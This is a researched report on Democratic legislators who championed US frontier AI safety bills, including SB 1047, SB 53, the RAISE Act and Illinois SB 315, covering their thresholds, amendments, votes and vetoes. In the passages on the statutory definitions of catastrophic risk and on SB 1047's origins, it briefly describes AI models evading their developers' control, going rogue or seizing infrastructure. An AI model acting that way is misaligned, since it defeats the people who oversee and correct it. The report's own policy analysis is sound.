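# Democratic legislators who championed frontier AI safety bills

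## What frontier AI safety bills are, and who counts as a champion

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws that aim to prevent disasters from the most capable AI models. They impose duties on the companies that build these models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, publishing a plan for handling what the tests find, or reporting accidents to a public agency. American legislators began writing these bills in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the technology famous. By October 2026, California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026) had each enacted one, and Congress had enacted none.

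Frontier AI safety bills have few lead authors, most of them Democrats. The main figures are California State Senator Scott Wiener, New York Assembly Member Alex Bores, Illinois State Representative Daniel Didech, US Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and US Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

These bills mostly identify "the most capable models" by the amount of computation used to train them. California's statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary pieces of arithmetic. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks.

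A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need more than three thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand chips running continuously would need a little under four months. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. A model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations falls outside the law even if it could help build a weapon. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models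 from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Most of the state bills use a revenue or spending threshold to limit the heavier duties to rich companies. A start-up with rich investors and hardly any customers would meet a spending threshold but not a revenue threshold. SB 53 reserves its main duties for a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used spending. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, it covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Bores's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), also used spending originally and had no revenue threshold. The version that passed in 2025, which the New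 York State Senate published as the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost at average cloud prices. It also covered some smaller models that learn from a frontier model's output, if their own training cost over $5 million.

Catastrophic risk is the other half of the definition. Under SB 53 it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of these ways:

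- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's most important exclusion is for risks from information that is already publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

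New York's legislators first used a different term, "critical harm", and a higher casualty threshold of at least 100 people dead or seriously injured. The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the Californian definition almost word for word, as does the engrossed text of Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both texts also adopt the $500 million revenue threshold. For most purposes, the three legislatures now define a frontier model and a catastrophe the same way.

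### Bills about other AI problems

State legislators file many AI bills, but few concern catastrophe. Eight days after SB 53 became law, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) contrasted bills on frontier models with others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. These bills differ in whom they regulate and for what. A deepfake bill covers content and the people who make or spread it. A bill on hiring algorithms places duties on employers, a children's chatbot bill regulates a consumer product, and a data center bill regulates a building and its demand for power and land. A frontier safety bill places duties on the model's developer, some of which apply before any customer has used the model, and addresses harm that is rare and very large.

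Bores himself separates frontier AI safety from other AI issues. In CBS News' *Alex Bores discusses his candidacy for Rep. Jerry Nadler's seat*, he called the RAISE Act, which deals with bioweapons and loss of control, "just one small piece" of AI policy and offered separate remedies for other worries. For deepfakes, he wanted devices to adopt by default C2PA, a technical standard that shows whether an image came from a real camera. For job losses, he proposed changes to the tax code, and for energy use, a rule requiring AI companies to bring their own green power.

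Some bills are only partly about frontier safety. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, House Bill 4705 in Illinois, would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". It also had provisions on audits of large frontier developers. This report includes the bill, which combines frontier safety with child protection, because of its frontier provisions.

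### How these bills pass, stall or change

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs it, often by helping to draft it and line up support. Elsewhere in the United States, "sponsor" means the legislator. Wiener was SB 53's author, and a California Legislature analysis of the bill lists three sponsors under the heading "source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

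A California author can also introduce a near-empty bill and fill it in later, as Wiener did with SB 53. MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, an article from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes how he first added two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047 and left out the safety reporting rules, with more expected after the governor's advisers reported. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so in more than forty years, so in practice an author whose bill is vetoed has to start over with a new one.

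In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. A bill has a lead sponsor in each chamber, and the RAISE Act's were Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported a near-unanimous Senate vote on June 12, 2025. The governor, Kathy Hochul, then had months to ask for changes. Under a chapter amendment, which MultiState explains in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor signs the original bill, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill that makes the changes she wants.

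*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert on the law, reports that Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025. Lawmakers introduced an amendment on January 6, 2026. It cleared the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the entire article that the original act had created and replaced it with a new one. The name "RAISE Act" therefore covers two quite different texts, and anyone who praises or attacks the act needs to specify which one they mean.

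Most bills in Congress never get a hearing or a vote. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee with authority over the subject, and the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether it gets either. Every pending bill dies when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsor has to introduce it again. Federal bills usually fail this way and are rarely vetoed. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023, so Lieu and Beyer have worked from the minority throughout that period.

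### Who counts as a champion

Journalists use the word "champion" freely. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an October 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, introduced Wiener and Bores as "AI safety champions" when both announced runs for Congress. This report uses the word more strictly and without implying approval. A champion is a legislator who writes a frontier safety bill or leads the effort for it, spends political capital on it, and persists after a setback.

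The record shows who carried a bill, but it is much harder to check whether carrying it hurt the legislator politically. Bores looks like the clearest case. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the super PAC Leading the Future, with money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and from co-founders of OpenAI and Palantir, spent over $7 million against him. But the same article reports that a committee with support from the AI company Anthropic spent $10 million in the race to help him, and Transformer reported that he raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, perhaps partly because donors who worry about AI are often wealthy. Since sponsoring such a bill can attract donations as well as opposition, it makes more sense to ask what a legislator put at risk when he acted than whether he came out ahead.

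Only legislators who have had a setback can show persistence. Wiener lost SB 1047 to a veto in 2024 and came back with SB 53. Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026. That September, Wiener's office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) that Bores, Wiener and Didech had asked AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development. Didech's persistence is harder to judge because his setback was mild. His combined bill did not become law, but SB 315, which he led in the House, did.

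Micah Lasher, the Assembly colleague who beat Bores in that primary, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios noted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. But co-sponsorship alone is not enough to make a legislator a champion. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors of the Assembly bill, with Bores as the lead, and counting them all would make the term too broad to be useful, since they hold nearly a third of the Assembly's 150 seats.

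Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* credits Lasher with bills on AI in hiring, AI in bank lending, health data and the effect of AI on jobs. It reports that Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against them, mostly because he found them too broad. The essay's author had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, so its verdict on the two men deserves somewhat less weight. The voting pattern, which the essay takes from reporting in Politico, still shows that a legislator can lead on catastrophic risk while resisting rules on everyday uses of AI, or the other way round.

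Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, meets all three tests. He and Blumenthal published an outline for AI legislation in September 2023 that included licensing. The outline did not lead to a law, and in September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing program. Hawley has also fought attempts from within his own party to stop states from regulating AI, which is a real political risk for a Republican because the president supports those attempts.

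So a legislator doesn't have to be a Democrat to count as a champion. The RAISE Act's Assembly sponsors include three Republicans, and Mary Edly-Allen, who led SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, calls it a "bipartisan law" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But Democratic champions share a set of pressures. Wiener and Bores needed the signatures of Democratic governors, looked to labor unions for support, and ran for Congress in safe seats where the primary decides the outcome. Hawley's difficulties have different sources, so comparing him with Wiener and Bores would mix up two kinds of political difficulty.

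A member who only holds hearings does not qualify as a champion. Questioning executives in public can educate colleagues and produce a record that later bills draw on, but it does not commit the member to a particular rule, so opponents have little to attack. Blumenthal would not have qualified if he had stopped after his hearings in the spring and summer of 2023. Endorsements are not enough for the same reason. Transformer quoted Beyer's support for a public statement on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2025, but he is considered here because of the disclosure bill he introduced in 2023. Beyer and Lieu are still borderline cases. Both wrote bills, but a proposal for a commission or for disclosure standards threatens few interests, and it is doubtful that either man had to use much political capital.

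Gounardes and Edly-Allen are also borderline cases. Each led a successful bill in one chamber, but most press coverage has gone to Bores and Didech, though The New Republic calls Gounardes the RAISE Act's "other champion". In Illinois, Edly-Allen's colleagues describe SB 315 as her law, while Wiener's office names Didech as its author. Both senators clearly meet the authorship criterion, but the evidence on cost and persistence is thinner.

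### The test case

The bills are easier to compare when each one has to deal with the same facts. The following company and model are invented.

A hypothetical company had $600 million in revenue last year and has just trained a general-purpose model with 2 x 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. The company's own tests show that the model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and nobody outside the company knows this. The company plans to release the model in six weeks to customers across the country, including in California, New York and Illinois.

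The company exceeds every threshold described above, with twice the computing threshold, $50 million more than the cost threshold and $100 million more than the revenue threshold. If its revenue were $400 million, it would avoid most of SB 53's duties but still fall under the RAISE Act as passed. The test result is harder to judge because "substantial help" is the company's own finding, while the state laws use the term "expert-level assistance" and disregard information already available elsewhere. A company that wanted to release on schedule could argue that its model only collects what a determined reader would find in a library. A large part of the difference between a strong bill and a weak one is how far it lets the company settle that argument by itself.

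### Legislators and bills, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the Democrats who led each measure, with the outcome of that measure by October 2026.

| Year | Legislator | Office | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ted Lieu | US representative, California | National AI Commission Act | Expired in committee, January 2025 |
| 2023 | Richard Blumenthal | US senator, Connecticut | Licensing framework with Josh Hawley (an outline, not a bill) | Led to no vote |
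| 2023 | Don Beyer | US representative, Virginia | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Expired in committee, January 2025 |
| 2024 | Scott Wiener | State senator, California | SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| 2025 | Scott Wiener | State senator, California | SB 53 | Newsom signed it, September 2025 |
| 2025 | Alex Bores | Assembly member, New York | RAISE Act (Assembly bill) | Governor Hochul signed the Senate companion, December 2025, and a rewritten text, March 2026 |
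| 2025 | Andrew Gounardes | State senator, New York | RAISE Act (Senate bill) | Became law as above |
| 2025 | Richard Blumenthal | US senator, Connecticut | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Hawley | Went to committee; not law |
| 2026 | Daniel Didech | State representative, Illinois | SB 315 (House lead) | Governor Pritzker signed it, July 2026 |
| 2026 | Mary Edly-Allen | State senator, Illinois | SB 315 (Senate lead) | Became law as above |

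## Safety duties backed by liability: Scott Wiener and SB 1047

Scott Wiener had been a legislator for twelve years before he proposed a law on AI. He joined the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, in 2011, won a State Senate seat in 2016, and became known for his work on housing. His SB 35, from 2017, made cities that had fallen behind on state housing targets approve qualifying projects without the usual local review. He then tried to override local zoning that banned apartment buildings near transit stops. SB 827 failed in its first committee in 2018, and SB 50 failed on the Senate floor in January 2020, a few weeks after Wiener amended it to give cities time to write their own plans. A later version, SB 79, became law in October 2025.

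Wiener's main technology law before AI was on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. After the Trump administration rolled back the federal rule, he wrote a California version, SB 822, and fought what he described to Mission Local as a "brutal fight" over it with the telecom and cable companies. An Assembly committee gutted the bill in June 2018, but he negotiated most of it back within weeks, and the bill passed that summer.

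SB 1047 followed much the same course. Wiener persisted despite strong resistance, conceded a lot in the last weeks, and introduced a new bill after he lost. He told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that California had stepped in on net neutrality and data privacy because the federal government had failed to, and that he had little confidence Congress would pass a strong AI safety law.

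### The dinners and the intent bill

In the podcast interview *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener says the subject came to him from his own district, where lab employees and start-up founders asked him to talk about AI safety. He then attended a series of dinners and salons with them. They were excited about the technology but worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the companies. According to Mission Local, the risks they had in mind were cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that go rogue and manipulate people or seize control of infrastructure.

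By September 2023, Scott Wiener had published an outline of his bill as SB 294. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature intends to do, and it could not advance at that stage of the year. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, presented it as a way to collect feedback before the full bill in January. The outline already contained most of SB 1047. Developers of frontier models would disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs, a reviewing body would assess the disclosures and conduct audits, and cloud companies would check who was renting enough computing power to train such a model. Companies that failed to take appropriate precautions against foreseeable risks would face "strong liability".

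Opponents later accused Wiener of drafting the bill in a closed circle. He rejects this, saying he texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and that "you could hear a pin drop". He also says he sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people who ended up opposing it. The text was certainly public five months before SB 1047, but the advice seems to have come largely from one side. The release names one outside group consulted, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Of the three outsiders it quotes in support, two worked on AI risk and the third was a venture investor.

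Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and at first hardly anyone objected. He told Albergotti that month that more people seemed angry about his bill to put speed limiters in new cars. By Wiener's account, this lasted about three months, until a few prominent X users who favor faster AI development attacked SB 1047.

The bill had three outside sponsors with different interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supplied much of the argument about catastrophic risk. It is tied to the research group that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth activist group, argued in its support letter that the covered models did not publicly exist yet but would soon. Economic Security California Action cared about corporate power. When the Senate first passed the bill, Economic Security California Action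 (2024) opened its statement with CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, and spoke of technology that serves more than "a few powerful tech companies".

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both chambers, imposes duties at each stage of a model's life. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of those with at least 3 x 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Whoever does that fine-tuning becomes the responsible developer.

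The bill calls a catastrophe a "critical harm". The term covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers harm on that scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill gives no number for "mass casualties".

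Before training starts, the developer must protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which means stopping the training and every copy the developer controls, but not copies that other people have downloaded. The developer must also adopt a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol must describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown precisely enough that an outsider could check whether the developer followed it. The developer must publish a redacted version, and the attorney general can demand the full one.

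Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general, the first due within 30 days of release, and the developer would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

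"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law. California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes in its summary of existing law. SB 1047 lists what courts should consider when the defendant is an AI developer: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compares with those of similar companies, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. No single factor is decisive.

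The bill would let the attorney general sue over violations of these duties, while victims would keep any claims they had under other laws. The penalty for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction against any violation, even if no one had been harmed.

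Enforcement would depend heavily on insiders, because outsiders rarely know what a company's tests have found. The bill therefore bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who go to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the rules or that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A report about a dangerous model is protected even if the company has broken no law. The protection also covers contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks.

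### The amendments

The first version was stricter. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability" and, if they could, to certify this under penalty of perjury. Those that could not had to follow a long list of safeguards during training. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later version of this mechanism a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

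In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the mechanism was confusing and removed it, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, a change open-source developers had wanted. But it tightened the bill elsewhere by making third-party audits mandatory and replacing an instruction to "refrain" from dangerous releases with a plain prohibition.

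The August amendments came largely from a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23. The company said it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. It called safety protocols "wet clay" and said it had found many ambiguities in its own the first time it applied it to a product. It proposed letting companies write their own protocols and holding them liable if a bad one contributed to a catastrophe.

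Wiener signaled early that he would compromise. In an August 5 interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said he was "not wedded" to the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen the law. The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions dated August 19 and August 22. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text as passed.

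| What Anthropic asked for | Text as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished; the Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board took over part of its work |
| Before any harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but a court can issue an injunction against any violation |
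| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Delete the rule on uniform prices for models and computing | Deleted |
| Delete references to perjury | Deleted |
| Delete customer checks by cloud providers | Checks kept |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours kept |

The legal standard also changed, from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care. The June version required a protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Under the final text, the developer owes reasonable care, which depends on how the company behaved rather than on what it can show about its model. A developer that took every sensible precaution but was unlucky would therefore have a much better defense.

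The June text also required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The legislature moved the start of audits up to 2026 in the final text but dropped the certificate, so developers do not need outside approval before release.

Under the amended bill, a fine required harm or an imminent threat, but an injunction did not. In an August 21 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now likely outweighed the drawbacks, but was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions too freely, and that the agency's binding rules for auditors might indirectly impose prescriptive standards. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still saw substantial problems with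 the bill's basic design.

### The floor votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly vote on August 28 was closer, and published counts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 to 9, with 41 being the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member chamber. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reported 49 to 15. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final count as 48 to 16, and FastDemocracy's roll call, under the same title, also lists 48 ayes. Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call as long as the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences.

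The Senate approved the Assembly's changes on August 29 by a final count of 30 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the count as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the bill had become milder.

The bill's four authors and coauthors were all Democrats, but some Republicans voted for it. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quotes Assembly Member Devon Mathis, a Republican, as saying on the floor that big technology companies should play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something". The state council of the Service Employees International Union backed the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

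### The test case under SB 1047

If Newsom had signed the bill and the invented company had trained its model in 2026, the model would have been over both thresholds, and the company's revenue would have made no difference.

The company's own test shows that the model gives substantial help toward a biological weapon, so the company can hardly claim that the model is incapable of enabling a critical harm. It could argue instead that the model only repeats public information. That argument is harder to make under SB 1047 than under SB 53, because SB 1047 excludes only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Facts that a trained biologist could piece together from scattered papers would probably not be excluded.

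The company then has to decide whether an unreasonable risk remains once its safeguards are in place. If it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and tests those refusals rigorously, it may conclude in good faith that the remaining risk is reasonable and release the model on schedule, without anyone's permission. The test result is not a reportable incident, because the bill limits that term to events such as theft of the model, failed controls or unauthorized use.

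The attorney general might therefore learn of the result only from the officer's statement, up to 30 days after release. An employee could report it sooner, and the attorney general could then ask a court to block the release. If the company released the model recklessly and someone used it in an attack, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $15 million, which is a tenth of the $150 million computing cost and 2.5 percent of last year's revenue. A repeat violation could cost $45 million. Damages would have no such cap, so they would be the main threat to a company of this size.

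### The argument for liability

The case for the bill rests on the premise that frontier models will soon be able to help cause mass harm. Critics called such harms hypothetical, which was true in the summer of 2024. Anthropic wrote that most existing systems could not yet help cause them, though it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. Wiener avoided talking about extinction. He told Frazier and colleagues in August 2024 that he was "not a doomer" and pointed to attacks on power grids and banks, which criminals already attempt without advanced AI.

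Liability answers this objection fairly well, since a developer who is right that the danger is imaginary will never have to pay damages. Anthropic made this point when recommending its own version. The argument works less well for SB 1047, which would also have required skeptics to pay for audits, protocols and annual statements.

The next premise is that companies will not take enough care unless the law makes them. Wiener told Albergotti that some labs took safety less seriously than others, and that self-regulation doesn't always work. He also often said that the bill would only hold companies to promises they had already made at the White House and in Seoul. That understated the bill, which would have backed those voluntary promises with audits, enforcement by the attorney general and a ban on risky releases.

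Wiener also argued that developers could already be sued, and that their exposure under ordinary law was far broader than anything in SB 1047. If so, it is harder to explain why the bill was needed. The best answer is that it spelled out what care means for an AI developer, created a written record for a court to judge, and let the state act before a disaster, none of which a victim's lawsuit does reliably.

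Liability also makes sense only if the developer could have prevented the harm. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. The Chamber of Commerce answered that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Wiener replied that the law could both punish the person who misuses a model and expect the developer to reduce the risk.

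Open-weight models are the hardest case for this premise. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download a copy and remove the safeguards. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reports that opponents feared companies would stop releasing such models rather than risk a lawsuit. Wiener pointed to two concessions: a developer need not be able to shut down copies it no longer controls, and someone who fine-tunes a model heavily enough takes over responsibility for it. He refused to exempt open models entirely because they can do harm too.

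Even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that its models' behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible until somebody else had fine-tuned the model using nearly a third of the computing power of a threshold-sized model. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that whole range of fine-tuning.

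When Frazier asked how an open developer could give reasonable assurance about a bad actor abroad, Wiener said he was not a technologist and referred him to people who do the testing. The later change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care helped, but a court might still have found that publishing the weights of a dangerous model is careless in itself, so the opponents' fear had some basis. What looks like a drafting error in the final text added to the uncertainty. Read literally, the text counts a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried people most.

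SB 1047 also defined which developers owed the duty, using thresholds of 10^26 operations of computing and $100 million in training costs. The most advanced models of mid-2024 used about a tenth of that much computing, and the committee conceded that a model of that size might someday prove dangerous while larger ones proved harmless. The bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million figure, so equally powerful models could have fallen outside the law as computing got cheaper. Wiener presented the fixed sum as an advantage because it reassured small developers that a regulator could not extend the law to them later.

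The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership in AI. Others predicted that AI companies would leave California. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. He added that opponents had made the same prediction about California's privacy law in 2018.

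Wiener's statement that it was "absolutely false" that developers could go to prison was harder to defend. No draft made it a crime to build a model that someone misused. But the June text still required a certification under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied in one could have been prosecuted under that version. The August amendments removed the perjury language.

The last premise is that a company will act differently beforehand if it might have to pay for a disaster. This holds only up to the amount the company can pay. A biological attack could do damage worth many times the test company's $600 million in revenue, and once a loss would bankrupt a company, a larger one deters it no further. This limit matters most for small and reckless developers. It is a good reason to keep some power to act before harm occurs, and it counts against Anthropic's wish to narrow the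 attorney general's injunctions further.

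## What a governor's signature costs: Gavin Newsom, the SB 1047 veto and SB 53

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, became governor of California in 2019. When SB 1047 reached his desk in September 2024, Wiener had little leverage over him. Overriding a veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate, which the bill had, and 54 in the Assembly, where it was six short. An override is probably harder for legislators in the governor's own party, because they depend on him to sign their other bills.

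Any new bill from Wiener would also need Newsom's signature, so Newsom could shape the next law without drafting any of it.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but accepted much of Wiener's case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols were necessary, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He disagreed with the view that national security risks were not California's concern. He also allowed that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did not act.

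Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill did set its thresholds by computing power and cost, and it would not have covered a cheap model trained on virus genetics. But that is a reason to write a wider bill or a second one, since a veto leaves the small models unregulated too. The objection also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same computing threshold.

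Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His argument suits software that screens job applicants or guides medical treatment, where the danger depends on the setting, but it fits catastrophic risk badly because a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary home. His complaint is fairer when applied to cost, since a developer would have paid for the protocol and the yearly audit even if its customers used the model to summarize email.

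Newsom's third objection was about evidence. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably a study of how quickly its abilities were growing and where they might lead. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was still developing guidance on national security risks. The evidence was thin in 2024, but SB 1047 would have produced more by making developers test their models and document the results.

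Newsom also said that regulation must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was more flexible than SB 53 in this respect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, explains that SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would have adopted regulations to update which models the law covered. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Newsom overstated the board's role when he described it as overseeing the development of frontier models. It would have issued guidance and set auditing standards, but developers would not have needed its approval for a model.

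Newsom did not object to liability, mandatory audits or the shutdown duty in his veto message, but SB 53, which he later signed, included none of them. His stated reasons therefore explain little of what changed between the two bills.

### The motives others saw

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) states that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of the tech industry's objections. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, more cautiously says only that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

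A California governor has reasons to listen to the AI industry even if nobody lobbies him. Newsom opened his SB 1047 veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's finances have grown more dependent on them since then. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

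Newsom was also widely expected to run for president, and a candidate might not want a reputation for driving companies away. But the same ambition could have led him to sign a safety law that voters liked. The evidence for either motive is circumstantial, although industry pressure would explain why the liability and audit provisions disappeared, which the veto message doesn't explain.

### The working group and its report

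The bill's three outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In their statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation. Newsom meanwhile asked a group of experts for the evidence he had said was missing.

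Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025.

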